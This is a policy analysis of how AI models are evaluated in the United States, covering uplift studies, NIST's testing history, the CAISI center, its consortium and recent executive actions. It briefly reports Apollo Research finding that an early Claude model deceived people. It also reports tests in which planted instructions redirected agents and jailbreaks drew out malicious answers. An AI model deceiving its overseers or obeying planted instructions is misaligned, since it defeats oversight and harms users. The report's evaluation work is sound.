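**The participants** should resemble the people whose actions would create the risk. Sehwag told FedScoop that DualChem aimed to measure the help a "novice" could get, but a person with a chemistry degree is a novice only compared with a specialist. The result may not apply to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, who might gain more from basic explanations or be unable to use them at all. Measuring uplift for experts also matters, because a small uplift for a skilled chemist could be more dangerous than a large one for someone who would fail at a later step.

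A study with few participants can reliably detect only large effects. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students, about half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to GPT-4 was associated with an increase in accuracy of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. With 25 people in each group, a study has 80% power only for large effects, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. OpenAI's result was therefore compatible with both no uplift and a worrying amount of uplift.

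The tasks have to resemble the difficult parts of a harmful project without teaching the participants to carry it out. Researchers usually substitute harmless tasks or written questions, which makes a study safer but may change what it measures. Zhang and colleagues gave novices computer-based biology tasks and found that those with AI did better than those with only the internet, and in some cases better than experts.

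Results from a real laboratory have been less clear. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of practical biology tasks. About 5% of those with AI models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The two studies are compatible, because a model can be very good at answering questions about a procedure but much less help to someone who lacks the manual skill to carry it out. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

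**The outcome** can be accuracy, time, the share of people who finish, or the quality of their work as judged by experts who don't know which group produced it. How large a result looks also depends on whether it is reported as an absolute or a relative change. DualChem's increase from 32% to 48% can be reported as a gain of 16 percentage points or of 50%. If a model raised the chance of completing a dangerous task from 1% to 3%, the gain would be only 2 points, but three times as many people would succeed. For a risk that a single person could create, the average may also be the wrong measure, since a model that helped only the best tenth of participants would barely change it.

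Researchers must also decide whether the model they test can refuse requests. Testing it with its normal safeguards shows what the product offers an ordinary user, while removing them shows what would become available if an attacker got around the safeguards or stole the model. A low score with the safeguards on might mean that they work well, that the model is weak at chemistry, or both.

**The report** should let readers see all these decisions. Medical researchers use a checklist called CONSORT for reporting randomised trials, and many of its items would suit an uplift study, such as how the researchers assigned participants to groups, how many dropped out and which outcome they had chosen in advance. Registering that outcome before the study begins stops researchers from measuring several and reporting only the one that showed an effect. An AI study would also need to name the exact version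 of the model, its tools and any training the participants had in using it. Some task details would be too hazardous to publish, so readers would still have to trust part of the study or rely on someone allowed to check it.

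## What can a public body add to private testing?

Private testers already do most AI model testing, often quickly and well. A public body can add data and knowledge of threats that only governments hold, and it does not depend on a developer for its income. Its other supposed advantages, such as secret test questions and access to models before release, are also available to private testers.

### What private testers already do

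Developers do the largest share of the testing. Their staff can test a model during training, read its internal records, switch off its safeguards and quickly repeat a test if a result looks odd. Outsiders rarely get comparable access. But developers also decide which tests to run, which results are good enough and how much to publish, and a bad result can delay a very expensive product.

Some developers also invite outside evaluators. METR mainly measures what AI agents can do without supervision, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it deceived people at a high rate, and advised against releasing that version. The public knows about this advice because Anthropic chose to publish it when it released the finished model. A few months later, METR disclosed in its report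 on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR said this condition did not apply to its other published reports.

Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that it has still faced complaints about personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Christiano was also head of AI safety at the center in 2024. A government tester recruits from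 the same small field, so it doesn't escape this problem entirely.

Industry groups help companies share methods. MLCommons, an association of technology companies and universities, grades chatbots with AILuminate, a test of about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. It keeps roughly half of the prompts hidden. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes advice on testing and helps its members exchange information about threats.

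Public trackers, such as Gray Swan's, run the same tests on many companies' models and can publish scores within weeks of a release. A tracker can use the same paid access as any other customer, without an invitation. But with that access it can test only the finished product, with the safeguards on, after its public release. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and do not measure how much a model's answers vary or how often it writes insecure software.

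### Face recognition as a precedent

NIST has tested commercial face recognition software since 2000. A developer sends NIST a compiled copy of its program, and NIST runs the program on its own computers against photographs that the developer never sees. NIST tests every program on the same photographs and publishes the results under each developer's name.

NIST keeps the test running for years, so buyers can also follow the technology's progress. In 2018 NIST reported that the best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014.

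The best-known study in the series came out in December 2019 and examined differences between demographic groups. Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A *false positive* is a match between two different people, which can make an innocent person a suspect. A *false negative* is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, which can stop a traveller at a border gate. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

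For NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), Patrick Grother and his colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The border photographs were of lower quality because officers had to take them quickly in poor conditions. Only the mugshots came with a record of the person's race, so for the other collections the researchers used country of birth instead.

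The study needed so many photographs because the errors are rare. If a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, a tester needs about 10 million pairs to see 100 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The tester needs that many pairs for each group in the comparison. NIST could do this because federal agencies already held the photographs, along with each person's age and sex. A company could collect faces from the web, but it would know much less about the people in them. Clearview AI collected faces this way, and several European regulators fined it for doing so.

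Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others, which NIST calls a demographic differential. The largest gaps were in false positives, which for many algorithms were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. If a police force's software made one false match in 10,000 comparisons of white men, a hundredfold gap would mean one in 100 for the worst-affected group. False negatives varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three. FedScoop reported that errors were generally more common for people of colour than for white people, and for women than for men. But some algorithms from Asian developers had little or no gap between Asian and white faces.

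Both sides of the argument over face recognition found support in the results. The Los Angeles Times (2019) predicted that the study would not settle the dispute, because NIST called earlier research on bias "incomplete" but confirmed similar trends. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents companies that sell such systems, stressed that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between groups. Both readings can be right, because most products can have a fault that the best ones lack. This is a good reason to test every vendor in the same way and publish the names, since a police force can learn very little about the product it is buying from an industry average.

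Participation was voluntary, and Amazon, which was selling face recognition to American police, did not take part. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech* reports that NIST's Craig Watson said Amazon's cloud-based software did not work with NIST's testing procedure. The test therefore covered Microsoft and dozens of lesser-known companies but missed a product that had caused much of the public concern.

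Amazon's reason for staying out applies to most leading AI models today. Developers run these models on servers they own or rent and are unwilling to hand over a copy. NIST would usually have to send its questions to those servers, where the developer could record them and train the next model on them. Face recognition and DNA sequencing can also be checked against correct answers, which most tests of AI risk lack.

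### NIST's hidden tests for AI models

NIST is trying to apply the same approach to AI models through its AI Technology Evaluation, which it launched in July 2026. Outside organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. A *data provider* gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and learns how well the leading models do. A *model provider* submits a model and learns how it compares with others on data it cannot have trained on. NIST handles both the datasets and the models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive but not secret information.

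In the first three tasks, models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). A laboratory with years of unpublished microscope images could use the service to find out which model interprets them best, without building its own test. The images would also stay private, so they could still be used to test later models.

The project is still small. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results for one model. It plans to grow to hundreds of tasks in four phases, but gives no dates and says the pace will depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST will publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty of its score. It warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* against assuming that a model will do equally well on new tasks.

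None of the opening tasks measures a danger such as help with a cyberattack. The platform could host such a test later, since its protections suit any data that would lose its value if leaked. For now, the platform is evidence that NIST can run hidden tests of AI models, but it adds little to our knowledge of their risks.

Private testers can also keep test data hidden. MLCommons keeps part of its test secret, and Scale does the same with DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it built with the center's advice. Google DeepMind has also tried to protect test questions when they run on the developer's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments, which in principle let a tester question a model without the tester seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions. If the method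 proves practical, private testers could offer the protection that NIST gives by running face recognition software on its own machines. The center has been working on the same problem, and in March 2026 NIST announced a research collaboration on evaluations that meet the requirements of both developers and data owners.

A government has the greatest advantage in hidden test data when the data already exist and no one else is allowed to have them, as with the visa photographs. For most AI tests, someone has to write the questions, and private companies can also hire experts, such as chemists, to do that.

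### What developers give the center

The center tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers, separate from consortium membership. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST has not published a list of these evaluations, so outsiders don't know how many covered American models or how thorough each one was.

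Developers often provide the center with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. In slides from March 2026, NIST lists two further benefits of agreements with developers: the center can share its results with the developer in confidence, and the developer waives the terms of service that would otherwise forbid attempts to break the safeguards. An ordinary customer who tried the same attacks might lose their account.

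This access has produced useful findings. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with a way of taking over the agent could have controlled the computer systems it was using about 50% of the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The example is good evidence that government testers can do more than recheck benchmark scores, although a skilled private team might have found the flaws too.

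Other parts of the government make the more distinctive contribution. The center chairs the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings together experts from the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They can take part in evaluations, comment on them and use the findings in their own work. A university chemist can check a model's answer against published research, but if the answer goes beyond that research, it may take someone who knows the classified work to tell whether it is a real shortcut or a plausible mistake.

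Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, shows how a public body can help private testing without revealing its secrets. The agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology was becoming dangerous, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter. No private evaluator could have written that list with the same authority. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter was about 96% accurate at separating worrying conversations from harmless ones in early tests.

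There is much less public evidence about what TRAINS itself has contributed. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models would be tested in classified environments, but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. The White House had reined in the center by June, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

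Private testers such as METR and Apollo have also had access to models before release, and the center gets it the same way, by asking.

### What the center has published

The center's detailed public evaluations have focused on Chinese models, which President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to examine. Three of these evaluations show how its methods have developed.

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. In software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. In a simulated office, attackers planted instructions telling AI agents to abandon their user's task and, for example, send phishing emails or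 steal passwords. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common technique to get around safeguards, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests and the American models answered 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

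A gap between 94% and 8% is far too large to be due to chance, but the 8% may make the American models look safer than they are. Their developers could have trained them to resist a technique that was already common, and a determined attacker would try others. NIST says in its March 2026 slides that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt. The center has since built a system that searches for new attacks automatically, which is a fairer test.

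The center also counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many from DeepSeek as from the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates" when he announced the results. A tester that doesn't need the developers' money can still have an interest in whose models do best. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to publish enough detail for others to repeat them.

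A public tester can also make its own results harder to compare by changing its tests. The center's December 2025 censorship test used a larger set of questions, and NIST warned that the scores were not directly comparable with those from September.

**DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026.** The next DeepSeek evaluation had a better design. The center committed itself to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Some of the results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026):

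| Benchmark | Who could see the tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | The center only | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | A few outside parties | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Drawn from a university's training platform | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
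| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model appeared about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The center found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. In the table, DeepSeek's model is within five points of Opus on the public tests, and ahead of it in mathematics, but trails by 16 or 17 points on the two held-out tests.

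DeepSeek could have produced that pattern by training on public test questions, but its model may instead be weaker on long, difficult tasks. All three models score at least 90% on the public science and mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap. DeepSeek also trails Opus by 14 points on the hacking puzzles, which the center did not hold out. The held-out tests therefore showed that DeepSeek was further behind than its public science and mathematics scores suggested, but they do not prove that it trained on the answers. One of the two held-out tests, ARC-AGI-2, came from the ARC Prize Foundation, a private non-profit.

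To combine the benchmarks, the center used item response theory, as Ellison and colleagues did for biology tests. In the center's version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converted the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, scored 749. The margins of error were 28 points for DeepSeek and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so the difference could be due to chance.

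The weighting is open to criticism. The center weighted five subjects equally but used three benchmarks for mathematics and only one each for abstract reasoning and hacking, so each of those two benchmarks counted three times as much as any mathematics benchmark. The center also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. It gave margins of error for the models' abilities but not for the headline eight-month lag. Different, equally reasonable weights might have given six months or ten.

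DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more across the seven. The September 2025 evaluation had found that a comparable American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's. The center deserves credit for publishing a result that did not suit the administration's case for American AI.

In July 2026, the center and UK AISI jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They worked quickly, publishing a preliminary assessment one week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for letting anyone download it.

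On ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model at hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven.

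NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists several limits of its results. The network had no defenders, and noisy attacks carried no penalty. Kimi K3's overall score came from a single benchmark, so its margin of error was wider than those of other models. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI has separately acknowledged that its usual setup probably underestimates downloadable models slightly, because it does not tune the test to get the best performance from each model.

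The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to compare abilities. But customers get those models with the safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its remaining safeguards. Kimi K3 may therefore be closer to a stronger American model in how much it could help an ordinary criminal than it is in ability, and it may even provide more help.

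A well-funded private group could have done much of this work, since Moonshot had already released Kimi K3 and Carnegie Mellon University had published ExploitBench. The comparison with American models without safeguards would be the hardest part to copy, because it depended on cooperation from those models' developers.

### Could independent evaluators do the work instead?

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* welcomes standard tests for the AI industry but argues that the free market should provide them, because compulsory government tests would slow American developers and could help established companies shut out competitors. The White House favours industry self-policing, and one official told Curi that the leading companies needed to agree on what they wanted.

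If companies choose and pay their own testers, an evaluator that gives harsh reports may lose customers to a more lenient one. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the policy framework of Anthropic, itself an AI developer, calls for independent evaluators with pooled funding because "self-assessment is not enough".

The most developed answer in the 2026 debate is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. Participating developers would pay a fee to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

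An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that a public body could make private testing more reliable. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported that a factory met the legal limit when it did not. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a trial at 473 factories. For half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. The researchers reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and that the factories also cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model, so rechecking might achieve less in AI.

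The clearinghouse's main weakness is that joining is optional. A developer with something to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a reason to join. There are also few leading developers, so if one or two left, it could cause a large budget shortfall.

Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that federal agencies can stay independent. They cite two Supreme Court cases: *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reading of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But the federal clearinghouse that would accredit the auditors would face the same pressure. An administration that disliked an auditor's findings could press the clearinghouse to withdraw that auditor's accreditation.

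### Accrediting the testers

*Accreditation* is a formal finding that a laboratory is competent to perform particular tests. An assessor checks the laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records, and often has it measure a sample whose value the assessor already knows. NIST has accredited laboratories since the 1970s through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program.

Public accreditation can be combined with private testing, as it is for encryption products. A company that wants to sell certain encryption products to the federal government hires a laboratory that NIST has accredited. The laboratory tests the product, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the report before they issue a certificate. The company still chooses and pays the tester, but a laboratory that passes bad products risks losing its accreditation. Companies have sometimes waited more than a year for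 the review, and in that time a leading AI developer would have replaced its model several times.

AI testing isn't ready for the kind of accreditation that encryption laboratories receive. Those laboratories test against a detailed standard, but AI has no agreed method that an assessor could watch a laboratory perform. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. An accreditor could check that a laboratory keeps good records, protects a developer's secrets and discloses conflicts of interest, but could not yet certify that the laboratory would judge a dangerous model correctly. The Center's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.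 For instance, a company could use an accredited but shallow test as a defence in court.

Legislators have acted before the methods are written. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the early state laws as groundwork for auditors similar to financial accounting firms. Illinois already requires an audit of AI developers, but, as Bramwell (2026) complains in *Column*, the profession its law describes doesn't exist. Private bodies such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board already assess laboratories in other fields, so accreditation need not come from NIST. But someone has to write the methods first, and the consortium could help.

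### What would still need a government

Private evaluators with independent funding could take over most of the testing described here. They could write hidden questions, give every vendor the same test, publish the results and, where developers agreed, test models before release. They would probably do some of this better than the center, because the center has to follow each administration's priorities. They might also be more open than the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has refused to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework.

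Classified knowledge is the clearest exception. A government could give a few private testers security clearances, as it does with defence contractors, but it would still have to choose them and decide what to tell them. Similarly, the owner of sensitive records such as visa photographs can let an outsider run a test on them but will want to control how it is done.

Only a government can compel a developer to take part, and the United States has so far chosen not to use this advantage. NIST has no such power, so every test described in this section of an unreleased American model depended on the developer's consent. A law could require access without making the government the tester. For example, it could require each developer to admit an auditor from the clearinghouse, which would also bring in companies that would otherwise stay out.

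The government also needs testers of its own to advise it in an emergency. If a newly released model appeared able to hack into power stations, the president's advisers would want an assessment within hours from people who could see both the model and the intelligence reports. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged center, with its own high-security computers, that could provide this. The think tank estimates that the center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

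## Who controls what is tested and what is published?

NIST has the final say over what the consortium publishes. In June 2026, the White House reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations of particular models, and it has kept the government's new framework for testing models secret. Companies have no formal control over either body. But they make up just over half of the consortium's founding members and own nearly all the leading models, so they have many chances to influence a test before NIST approves it.

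### Who the members are

NIST published the consortium's first member list in February 2024. It names 222 organisations, counting repeated names once and institutes of the same university as one. The table sorts them by legal form and main activity. Banks, law firms and consultancies count as companies. Groups whose members are mainly companies count as industry associations, and hospitals, think tanks and professional societies count as other non-profits.

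| Type | Members | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | 53% | OpenAI, Pfizer, Wells Fargo |
| Industry associations | 13 | 6% | Frontier Model Forum, Bank Policy Institute |
| Universities | 36 | 16% | Princeton, Ohio State |
| Other non-profits | 53 | 24% | METR, RAND, National Fair Housing Alliance |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% | California's technology department |

About a dozen members are hard to classify. BSI Group America, for example, is the commercial American arm of Britain's national standards body. Reclassifying them all in the same direction would change the companies' share by only about five percentage points.

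The companies want different things from a test. Fewer than 20 build large general-purpose models. Ten are banks, card networks or investment firms, which mostly buy AI and would benefit from a test that exposed a supplier's faults. Others, including the four largest accounting firms, sell audits or testing and would earn more if customers demanded thorough tests.

Only about a dozen of the 53 non-profits work mainly on civil rights, privacy, labour or similar causes, and two of those were missing from the October 2026 list.

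### How a company could shape a test

A company can influence a method without a vote. A large developer can afford to staff all six task groups, which few small non-profits can do. Whoever writes the first draft between meetings also has influence, because that person picks the definitions, examples and default settings that the rest of the group then spends its time amending.

Small choices, such as how many attempts a test allows, can determine how good a model's safeguards look. A developer's specialist could argue in good faith for allowing one attempt, because most users never try to break a safeguard. That choice would still make the developer's product look better.

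Developers also know things that other members cannot check. If a developer's engineer tells a task group that a proposed test gives unstable results on an unreleased model, no other member can run the test to check the claim. A developer could also try the test privately, see its model do badly and then object to the test on other grounds.

A seat on a steering committee gives a member some say in which subjects the consortium takes up. The choice of subjects may matter more than the wording of any one test, because a risk will not get a test if no group studies it.

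Company influence can make tests either weaker or more demanding. A leading developer might support a demanding test that costs a million dollars to run, knowing that a start-up could not afford it.

### Research on standards committees

In a 1990 study of standards committees for technologies other than AI, Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu found that a technology was more likely to be chosen if larger firms supported it and if its supporters submitted more written contributions. This suggests that a well-staffed company has an advantage on both counts.

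There is less evidence on AI. In 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues published interviews with 17 experts about how industry might capture AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, and "information management", in which companies control what policymakers know, came up in nine. These are opinions about AI policy in general, but developers could use both methods in a consortium that relies on their models and data.

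The European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act has a similar make-up to the consortium. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 committee members it examined came from companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies. These figures measure attendance, not influence, and neither the group's report nor the interviews show that a company weakened a particular AI test.

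Europe does more than the United States to fund opposing views. EU law requires standards bodies to encourage participation by groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses, and the EU funds some of these groups. They can comment on drafts but cannot vote. NIST could not provide similar funding under the consortium's agreement, because US law bars federal laboratories from funding their CRADA partners.

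### Would tests be weak without developers?

Defenders of industry's role reply that tests written without developers would be technically weak. They have a good point about running the tests, because developers know which prompts and tools get the most out of a model, and only they can supply a version without safeguards.

The reply is much less convincing about what to test. A chemist can know which steps of a synthesis would stop an amateur without having built a language model, and a bank can decide how often it will tolerate an error. Developers also have an interest in where a threshold is set. A task group could therefore take developers' advice on how to run a test but leave the choice of harms and thresholds to members whose systems will not be tested. NIST has enough authority over the consortium to divide the work this way, but the published terms do not require it.

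### What the public can see of the consortium

Outsiders cannot yet tell how much companies shape the consortium's methods. They can see who the members are, what the task groups are for and how an organisation joins. NIST says on its main consortium page, though not on its application page, that the work "will be open and transparent". But it has not published who sits on the steering committees, who attends meetings, who writes the drafts or which proposals a group rejects. A researcher could not repeat Weiss and Sirbu's study on the consortium, because members' written contributions are not public.

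The limits on members' public statements widen the gap. But the records might show that NIST's staff regularly overrule developers, and outsiders would not know that either.

When NIST releases the full zero draft on testing, anyone can indirectly check where its changes came from by comparing it with the July 2025 outline and the public comments. Any change that no public comment asked for must have come from NIST's staff or from a less open channel, such as the consortium, but the comparison would not show which.

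### A new director, a deleted page

There is more public information about political control of the center, though much of it comes from people who would not give their names.

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, started work as the center's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and was no longer in the post by Thursday. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a Commerce Department spokesman announced that Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, would be the next director. An unnamed department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to Mitchell, Burns was still "in the onboarding process" at the time.

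Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a different account, which anonymous sources gave to the Washington Post. They said the White House pushed Burns out and that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. In both accounts the department replaced Burns, but they differ on who made the decision and why. A government can reasonably worry about a tester's ties to a company he will test, but it usually handles them by keeping him out of decisions about that company.

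Later in May the Commerce Department deleted the web page that had announced the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, which draws on a Reuters report, says the link first produced an error message and later led to the center's website. Neither the department nor the White House explained the deletion. The center continued to operate, and the deletion does not show that the agreements ended. Several federal officials had publicly questioned whether the government should hold unreleased models, because foreign spies might try to steal them.

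### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gives security agencies the main role in testing advanced models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to set up two things.

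The first was a classified benchmarking process to assess how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The agencies also had to set the level of ability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify that level. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer, since this first release is limited. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The final order states that it does not authorise compulsory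 licensing of new models.

The order does not mention the center or the consortium. NIST's only part in this process is through its director, whom the agencies consult along with several White House officials. The United States therefore has three separate arrangements:

| | The consortium | The center's tests | The process under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General methods | Particular models | Cyber abilities of particular models |
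| Basis | Research agreement with NIST | Voluntary agreements with developers; none needed for public models | Executive order; developers join voluntarily |
| Who decides | NIST's consortium manager | The center, under Commerce | The NSA director |
| Who sees the results | Members, then the public if NIST publishes | The government and the developer; the public in some cases | Officials with clearance; others "as appropriate" |

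The order is ambiguous about who decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. It gives "such a determination" to the NSA director right after mentioning both that sharing and the threshold for covered models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, took this to mean that the director also decides when to share assessments. If he is right, one official can decide what counts as dangerous, which models meet that definition and who is told.

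The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways a risky model could escape review: its developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The process also covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful with biological weapons would not be covered, though the center could still test it under a separate agreement.

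More than a week after Trump signed the order, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (16 June 2026) argued that cuts to federal agencies had undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI risks.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing reports on its evaluations while the government carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the sources named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The sources linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would continue its evaluations inside the government.

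The White House neither confirmed nor denied the report, and its spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials reportedly complained that the executive order had assigned work the center was already doing to a new group.

Events that month showed how little influence the center had. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export control office sent Anthropic a directive about its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI policies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, but its results had little effect on the decision. The suspension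 also gave other developers a reason to join the voluntary framework, because it showed that the government could take a product off the market.

Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that some results would have to stay secret, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center had used its reports to warn American businesses about flaws in Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and said the agency should work with the center.

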